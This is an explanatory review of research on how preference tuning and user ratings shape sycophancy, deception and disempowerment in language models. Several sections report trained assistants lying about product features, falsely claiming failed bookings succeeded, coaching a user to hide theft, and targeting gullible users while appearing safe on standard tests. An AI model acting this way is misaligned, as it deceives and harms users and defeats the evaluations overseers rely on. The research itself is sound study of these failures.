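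Even if raters favour agreement, a model may have learned to agree before preference tuning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference tuning, the models learn to imitate example replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. By the end of that stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

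Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. In two of the three model families, preference data and fine-tuning data activated it about equally. In all three, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were fine-tuning data. This suggests, but does not prove, that fine-tuning data contribute to sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent in models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. By contrast, the models Yang and colleagues tested at the same early stage scored 59–78% for giving up correct answers under pressure. The two studies' results differ for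 the earliest stage, but in both the behaviour is present before preference tuning. Ratings could still have contributed indirectly if preference-tuned assistants wrote some of the example replies used in training.

### Thumbs-up ratings on Claude.ai

Agreement and missing hedges may or may not harm the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for potentially harmful conversations. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

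A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning the potential of a conversation to have one of these effects. There are three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential, as when an assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion potential, as when a user lets the assistant decide whether they are a good person.
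- Action distortion potential, as when a user relies on the assistant to script messages to a partner.

Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The researchers recorded dependence separately, as a factor that might make disempowerment more likely.

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

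Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users usually invited it, with requests such as "what should I do?" or "write this for me".

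The researchers also graded 563,612 Claude.ai interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds.

Approval was well below the baseline, however, in conversations where the user appeared to have already adopted the assistant's value judgments or acted on its advice or scripts. Some users had sent a message that the assistant drafted, then returned with regrets such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval stayed above the baseline where users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they still believed it.

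This reversal suggests that people may judge an assistant's help differently once they know its consequences. But the method partly explains the low approval. The researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Users who sent a scripted message and were happy with the result may never have returned to say so.

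The higher approval of flagged conversations also cannot show which of two replies to the same prompt users would prefer, because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, with no alternative reply for comparison. People who ask for a firm verdict may be pleased to get one, but they might have been equally pleased with a reply that helped them think. They may also differ from people who ask for help with code. Approval was higher within each subject area too, but a subject such as relationships still covers many kinds of request.

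Timing could also explain part of the difference. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in late 2024 to 84% a year later. Flagged conversations also became more common, so they came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. No month's rate exceeded 83.7%, so timing could account for up to about four percentage points of the difference.

People may also rate a conversation mainly when it is unusually good or bad. The researchers did not follow users after the conversation, so they could not tell whether most of the flagged conversations did any harm.

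### Testing the reward model directly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also ran a test that did compare replies to the same prompt. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision, that invited a disempowering reply. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model told to be as validating and directive as possible. A standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model graded whether each reply supported disempowerment.

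The researchers then kept whichever of N replies the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection), with N up to 32. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For comparison, the researchers used two artificial selectors, one that chose a disempowering reply whenever there was one and another that avoided such replies whenever it could.

Suppose 40% of the replies to a prompt are disempowering. With four replies, a selector that picks a disempowering reply whenever one is available would pick one 87% of the time, while a selector that avoids them whenever possible would pick one only 3% of the time. A reward model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment would pick one 40% of the time, regardless of the number of replies.

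The real reward model behaved much like this last case. Selecting replies by its scores did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies, even with 32 replies to choose from. By the covariance rule, reward and disempowerment were close to unrelated on average across these prompts.

The rate of disempowering replies did not climb with N, as it should have if this reward model favoured them. This suggests that the model scores such replies about the same as others, although the thumbs-up data might lead one to expect higher scores. Optimising against this reward model would probably not make the problem much worse on prompts like these, but an assistant that already gives disempowering replies would keep giving them unless some other part of its training discouraged them.

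The average could be near zero even if the reward model favours disempowering replies to some prompts and penalises them on others, because the two would cancel out. In one of the researchers' examples of a disempowering reply being favoured, a tired user who has a report due and has not eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that orders the user to stop and eat scored 0.838. Another gave the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation better, and it scored −0.139. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

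The grading was also noisy. Some replies received different grades for no apparent reason, while others gave identical advice and differed only in a phrase such as "but you know best". Random errors make a real preference harder to detect, so the reward model could have an undetected modest preference in either direction. The test covers only one company's reward model and artificial prompts chosen to be difficult. Selecting from 32 replies is also fairly weak optimisation, and cannot show what would happen to behaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never produces.

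It is also unclear how harmful some of these replies would be. The tired user might be better off with a firm instruction to eat than with another question. If so, a reward model that favours the firm reply benefits that user, even though the grader counts the reply as disempowering. Someone who asks an assistant to make every such decision for months might fare differently, but the test had no real users, so it could not measure this.

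## Training models on immediate ratings and on later outcomes

Researchers test the second step of the claim, that tuning strengthens a trait, by training copies of one starting model on different signals. The most informative experiments also track what happens to users who follow the models' advice, to show whether approval and outcomes rise and fall together during training.

### Rating a forecast or an outcome

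Someone who rates advice straight away has to forecast its result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives a model a reason to distort the forecast. They define two quantities:

- Foresight value is the benefit a person expects after the conversation, averaged over the outcomes they now think likely.
- Hindsight value is the benefit averaged over outcomes from a simulation that has no access to the conversation.

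In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. The shop has two 8K sets, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 set whose resolution is not specified. If the assistant claims that the $1,010 set has 8K, the customer's foresight value is high, because they expect to get what they need at the lowest price. The hindsight value is low, because nothing in the simulation makes the claim true. A reply can raise hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better purchase. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant cannot exploit its errors by making the customer more optimistic.

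Liang and colleagues built three tasks of this kind: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each offered three options that differed in price and eight features. The assistant could see all the details, but the customer had to ask for them. Their measure of true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest option with that feature divided by the price paid. The $1,438 television scores 1, the $1,860 one scores 0.77 and the $1,010 one scores −1.

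A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It talked to assistants from two shops, decided what to buy and chose which shop's service it preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the ordinary version, the model chose between the shops before learning how the purchases turned out, and in the hindsight version it chose afterwards.

The table shows the shopping results for one small model, Llama-2-7B. Both measures are on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF.

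| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| DPO on immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| PPO on hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO on hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings while true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since the lowest possible score is −1. The assistants had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With Llama-3-8B, satisfaction also rose while utility fell on the restaurant and course tasks.

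Hindsight training still worked when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, although utility under PPO was slightly lower, at 0.12. But it did not remove every incentive to mislead, because customers usually learned only about the product they had bought. In one case, the hindsight-trained assistant told a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks about a $950 model, and left out a $770 model that also had them. The purchase scored 0.81, and the customer had no reason to complain. Hindsight ratings can correct only for consequences that the rater finds out about, so a student who doesn't notice a skill fading might still rate the assistant highly.

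The shopping task also makes deception unusually effective, because customers cannot check reviews or remember being misled on an earlier visit. Outside the task, training on immediate ratings did less damage. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training on the shopping task, 0.43 after training with immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight ratings.

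### Shoppers before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues also ran the shopping task with 200 people recruited online, using ten scenarios and two versions of Llama-3-8B tuned with DPO. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

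| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who surveyed customers at the end of the session would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained assistant. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for that assistant, which was mostly truthful (p = 0.0005), but not detectably for the other one (p = 0.47).

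This is some of the best evidence that the choice of training signal can affect outcomes for real people, because the two assistants came from the same starting model and participants were randomly assigned. But no participant used the untuned model, so the human results alone don't show how much of the gap came from harm by training on immediate ratings and how much from benefit by training on hindsight ratings. The simulations suggest both contributed, since utility fell under immediate ratings and rose under hindsight ratings.

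AI customers supplied the training preferences. To check these against human judgment, the researchers showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same shop as the AI in all ten, and the AI's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, so an AI that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

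The purchases were imaginary, and half the participants finished the study in less than five minutes. A bad purchase is a consequence that comes after the rating, but unlike dependence or skill loss, it happens once, the buyer recognises it immediately, and returning the product largely undoes it.

Slower harms would require a much longer simulation. One step is enough to find out whether a television has 8K, but a student's loss of practice might take months to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the rater sees further ahead. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, then after a rater has seen N steps, the unseen steps can still account for up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two assistants. With γ = 0.9, that is 31% after ten steps and less than 1% after fifty.

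### Users who reward bad advice

Deception about products is only one way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what else a model might learn from feedback like the thumbs-up data that companies can collect free from their users. They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking, and wants approval for continuing.
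- In booking assistance, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error.
- In action advice, a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication.
- In political questions, a user signals an opinion and asks what the assistant thinks.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After every round of conversations, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these examples with KTO, a method similar to DPO that does not need two replies to the same prompt, and then repeated the process with the updated assistant.

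Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy conversations, the assistant began encouraging users to do what they wanted. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for reassurance about taking medicine from work to sell, it called the plan clever and gave advice on hiding it. When helping with bookings, it falsely said that they had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. When advising users on what to do, it left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and users made that choice much more often. The assistant already agreed with users' political opinions often before training, and afterwards it agreed with extreme views too.

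Conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns, but a short horizon does not prevent harmful behaviour when users approve of the harmful reply straight away. Training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable, so it is a poor test of the effect of longer horizons.

Most people who seek help with an addiction would presumably not reward an assistant for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users and made only one group rate harmful encouragement highly. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, which described some as gullible or overdependent and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the assistant learned to give those users such replies and to behave properly with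 everyone else.

This follows from the covariance rule, which applies to each prompt separately. The profile is part of the prompt, so good feedback from 98% of users does not protect the other 2%. The profile does not have to mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the users' opening messages differed only in favourite colour, and the assistant learned to target the users who liked red. When the opening messages did not differ at all, the assistant had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% of those with the others.

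The first of the researchers' two main remedies was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the assistant's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the assistant looked safer than it was. Even without the added safety data, these tests often failed to detect the harmful training, especially when the assistant targeted only a few users.

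The second remedy was to have another AI model screen conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. Screening stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the screening model was less likely to catch. In therapy conversations, the screening model identified most harmful replies, but the assistant could still learn to encourage harm by training on borderline conversations that passed.

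The experiments show that ordinary tuning methods can teach a model to find and exploit users who reward bad advice. The effect is not limited to one small model, since replies also became more harmful in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But no real users took part, and the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences into the prompts, so the experiments don't show how many such users exist. The researchers also concede that the action-advice setup is unrealistic, because its users always enjoy the risky choice and give higher ratings afterwards. They judged harm mostly from the text of the replies.

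### Training for warmth

Preference tuning could also harm users indirectly, by strengthening a pleasant trait that brings a harmful one with it. Warmth may be such a trait. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made five models warmer, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They took real conversations with AI assistants, had each reply rewritten in a warmer style, and trained the models to imitate the results. The rewriting instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use reassurance, validation of feelings and the tone of a trusted friend while leaving every fact unchanged.

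Training for warmth nevertheless raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points across questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

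To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were also shorter than the originals, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. Four of the five warm models performed about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on these tests could miss the problem.

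The experiment isolates warmth unusually well, but it trained models to imitate example replies instead of tuning them on preferences. It supports the claim about ratings only if tuning on ratings also makes models warmer and that warmth has the same side effect. The evidence on whether raters favour warmth is mixed. In *ELEPHANT*, preferred replies to requests for advice offered more emotional validation, but a larger collection of preference data shows a different pattern for empathy.

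That collection comes from *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026), which combined four public preference datasets and used a language model to list the values each reply expressed, such as honesty, humour or empathy. When only one of two replies expressed empathy, that reply was chosen 31,157 times and rejected 35,352 times. This is weak evidence against a general preference for empathy, because human annotators confirmed only 38% of the empathy labels they checked.

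Arora and colleagues then used DPO to strengthen each of 15 values in eight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. If raters had chosen the reply without the target value, the researchers reversed the label. The experiment therefore tests what happens when training rewards a value, whether or not raters favoured it.

The trained models used more empathetic and validating language than the originals, whichever value the training targeted. Empathetic language increased most in models trained for openness to other views. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse harmful requests more often, while training for deception, violence or creativity made them refuse less often. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

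However, the researchers measured these effects with a prompt that also told the trained models to express the target value. In models already trained as assistants, the prompt accounted for most of the increase. For Mistral's assistant, the share of replies expressing the target value rose from 2.8% to 4.5% with training alone, to 42.9% with the prompt alone, and to 48.8% with both. Much of the extra validation may therefore have come from the prompt. Training alone had a larger effect on Mistral's base model, which had learned only to predict text. There, the share rose from 1.6% to 10.5%.

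### Comparisons that nobody judged

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct effect of preference tuning on sycophancy, but the effect did not depend on raters favouring agreement. The study examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The test used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. After each answer, the user objected, for example by telling the model to admit its mistake. The model gave up correct answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it.

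About half of the DPO data came from a shortcut called delta learning. The developers took the chosen reply from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, assuming the large model's reply would usually be better, and had nobody compare the two. The large model was also 22.5 times more likely than the small one to give up a correct answer under pressure. Training only on these pairs raised the sycophancy rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, making the small model's replies the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

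A repeat of the experiment used replies from 15 pairs of models. The ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. DPO can therefore transfer differences between the source models that the developers did not intend to transfer. Training the model only to imitate the chosen replies increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

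The transfer was hard to detect in the data. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contained a factual correction from the user, and none of the chosen replies in those examples gave in to a false claim. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Most audits of preference data look for visible agreement in preferred replies, so they could miss a dataset that makes a model sycophantic. The result also supports only part of the original claim, because preference tuning strengthened the trait but human approval was not the reason.

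Different comparison data can reduce sycophancy instead. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its official DPO stage, in which an AI judge compared replies from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with pairs from the same large and small models, sycophancy more than doubled.

Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on a similar measure and found changes in the same directions. After DPO, the rate at which models gave up correct answers rose from 60.5% to 63.8% in OLMo 3 and fell from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3. The much smaller rise in OLMo 3 may reflect the test, which used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections. OLMo 3 already gave up most of its correct answers on this test before DPO.

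Yang and colleagues found some sign of selection for sycophancy in all three model families they studied. Chosen replies activated the internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones, even in families where the measured behaviour did not increase. But later training can increase sycophancy more. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, DPO raised OLMo 3's score by 2.2 percentage points, and the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, raised it by another 11.7 points.

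## One-session experiments on what people like and what helps them

When people rate a reply and then act on it, researchers can measure both how much they liked the reply and how well it served them. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, these measures diverged because one assistant had learned to make false claims, but they can also diverge when every reply is honest. Experiments on this usually last a single session, so they can only measure outcomes that appear within minutes, such as a solved problem or a willingness to apologise.

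### Choosing a plan and using it

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people multi-step mathematics and trivia questions with written plans for solving them. Each plan gave the steps and left the reader to find the answer, like the hint in the student's mechanics problem. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 questions.

Participants read a question and two plans for answering it, then picked the plan they expected to lead to a quick, correct answer, or called a tie. The software then gave them one of the plans at random, whatever they had picked, and revealed it one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for mathematics and a search tool for trivia. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

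A helpful plan, on the researchers' definition, is one that leads people to the right answer on their first try, and quickly. Simple averages could penalise a plan that happened to go to weaker solvers. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. They treated each question with a particular plan as one item:

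P(right on the first try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with skill and difficulty in place of two scores. A second equation relates skill and difficulty to the time people took on correct answers. Since both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful. Simple averages led to the same conclusions.

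The table shows how often each signal identified the more helpful of the two plans. Guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models' preferences | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent using the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With about 150 questions of each type, these percentages have a margin of error of about eight points, so users' preferences could be weakly informative. Each plan had only about seven attempts, which makes the helpfulness estimates noisy and limits how well any signal could predict them. Participants also had little reason to choose carefully, because their choices did not affect which plan they received.

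Balepur and colleagues randomly gave some participants the plan they had picked and others the one they had rejected, and accuracy and speed rarely differed between the two. Individual choices were therefore also poor predictors of which plan would help, so differences in taste don't explain why the majority's choice predicted poorly. Training a separate reward model for each user would not have closed the gap between what people liked and what helped them.

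People's choices hardly favoured the more helpful plans, so by the covariance rule, tuning on these preferences would leave the average helpfulness of plans roughly unchanged. The reward models' preferences were misleading for AI agents, since they picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35–43% of the time.

The plans were useful. Participants who chose to write their own plan instead were slower and less accurate.

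### What people noticed in the plans

Balepur and colleagues tested whether five simple features of a plan could predict preferences: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. These features explained 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences, but at most about 5% in helpfulness. For the preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models, they explained 37% of the variation in mathematics and 58% in trivia.

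Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step, and for trivia, shorter plans also worked better. The AI judges preferred trivia plans with more steps, which tended to work worse. Users and AI judges also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question and mathematics plans with repetitive wording, but neither feature had a detectable link to success.

Most users preferred the less helpful plan on 129 of the 300 questions. One of these questions gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games, along with her free throws and two-pointers per game, and asked how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most users picked a plan that worked with totals for all the games and divided at the end. The other plan divided the total by 15 first, so the remaining calculations used small numbers. Accuracy was 30% with the popular plan and 100% with the other.

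Both basketball plans were valid, which was typical. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with especially unhelpful plans and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. Checking plans for errors would therefore miss much of what makes them unhelpful. Raters who only read a plan also have trouble spotting these problems, because it is hard to tell in advance where people will make mistakes.

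### Advice about a conflict

Personal conflicts don't have known answers as mathematics problems do, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used other people's judgments as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. On requests for personal advice, the humans endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which made up fewer than a third of a typical model's replies.

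The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The human rate of siding with the writer is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with the forum would look lenient on these posts, so the advice requests are the fairer comparison.

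Three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, tested the effects on people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns.

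Afterwards, participants rated how much they thought they were in the right, the quality of the replies, and how likely they were to use the AI for similar questions. Willingness to repair the conflict was the average of three items on apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing their own behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic replies. All scales run from 1 to 7 except trust, which runs from 0 to 7.

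| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

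All these effects were statistically significant. The effects on people's judgments were smallest in the live chat, where participants already knew the other person and had their own view of what had happened. Even there, willingness to repair was about 10% lower with the sycophantic model. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

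Neither the tone of a reply (warm and human-like or neutral) nor its stated source (a person or an AI) significantly affected how far participants felt in the right or how willing they were to repair. Participants rated replies labelled as human-written higher than the same replies labelled as AI, by 0.64 points for quality and 0.67 for intention to return, but the label did not change the effect of sycophancy on their judgments. So telling people that advice comes from an AI may make them rate it lower without reducing its influence on them.

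Few studies address both the first and third steps of the claim for the same trait, as these experiments do. Audits of preference data had already found that raters often favour agreement, and in these experiments the replies that people rated more highly also made them less willing to apologise. The experiments don't test the second step, because the researchers used instructions instead of preference tuning to produce the sycophancy in the live chat.

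The instructions also set up an extreme contrast. According to an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The study had no neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants' dislike of the model that condemned them may therefore explain some of the difference in ratings, and pressure from that model may explain some of the difference in willingness to apologise.

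It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise was a worse outcome in the live chat. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the writer to be wrong. For the live chat, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and no one else judged who was wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Another experiment did include a neutral option. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI won 54.6% of the choices, against 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. This supports the finding that people like sycophancy even when they can compare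 it with something milder than condemnation, though nearly half chose one of the other two.

Ordinary assistants can be one-sided less obviously. In about 10,000 chatbot-assisted tasks, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that 62% of the considerations raised by an AI with no special instructions supported the participant's initial leaning. A user given such a reply still sees some arguments against their position. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, but models with similar endorsement rates may not give equally one-sided arguments.

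Cheng and colleagues use the word "dependence" in their title, but they measured only intention to return, with a single question at the end of the session. Someone who had received excellent advice would also expect to return. Detecting dependence requires following people over time, as a later month-long trial did. Cheng and colleagues also didn't follow up on the conflicts to see whether participants apologised in the following weeks or whether their relationships suffered.

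### Liking and accepting wrong answers

People may prefer a wrong answer to none, even when they doubt it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each evaluate 18 AI replies to general-knowledge questions. Some replies were correct, some contained invented information, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then invented ones, then refusals, although they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones.

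People preferred wrong answers to refusals, and not only because they failed to notice the errors. They seem to find a definite answer appealing in itself, so satisfaction ratings would reward a model for guessing. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Refusing some questions also did not lead people to rate the AI's other answers as more accurate than those of an AI that always answered.

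The test of overreliance is whether people accept an answer, which satisfaction doesn't show. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a warm style makes people accept more wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier found that training models for warmth made them less accurate. Yazan and colleagues instead kept the content of each answer the same and changed only its style.

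In one experiment, 199 people were randomly assigned to a neutral or a warm chatbot and answered six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot gave each person three correct and three incorrect answers. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!" and include emojis, emotional language and a friendly offer to continue. Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

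When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (log-odds 0.72, p = 0.030). For someone with an even chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's error, that would be a rise to about 67%. But several related results were not statistically significant:

- People's accuracy on questions where the chatbot was wrong was not reliably lower with the warm version (p = 0.347).
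- Agreement across all the chatbot's answers was not reliably higher (p = 0.077).
- Warmth did not detectably change whether people consulted other sources.

Agreement can rise without an equal fall in accuracy because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may choose another wrong one. Warmth had almost as large an estimated effect on agreement when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057), so it may increase agreement generally rather than make errors especially convincing. The evidence is suggestive and needs a larger replication, because it rests on one p-value of 0.030 among several outcomes tested.

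Individual habits mattered more than style. Of the 199 participants, 82 checked a non-AI source for every question and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check and more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong.

Explanations also made little difference in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). About 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Neither their confidence in their decisions (p = 0.652) nor how much they said they relied on the AI differed between conditions. Both measures are self-reports, so they don't rule out an effect on behaviour.

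Access to AI can affect people more than the AI's style does. Across five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped giving that answer when AI advice was available, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, they became more confident and less accurate. Rewarding accuracy reduced the problem but did not remove it. These experiments compared AI with no AI, so they cannot show whether preference tuning contributes.

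People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

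Conversation persuaded people substantially more than a plain statement of the AI's answer did, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused people to change their minds.

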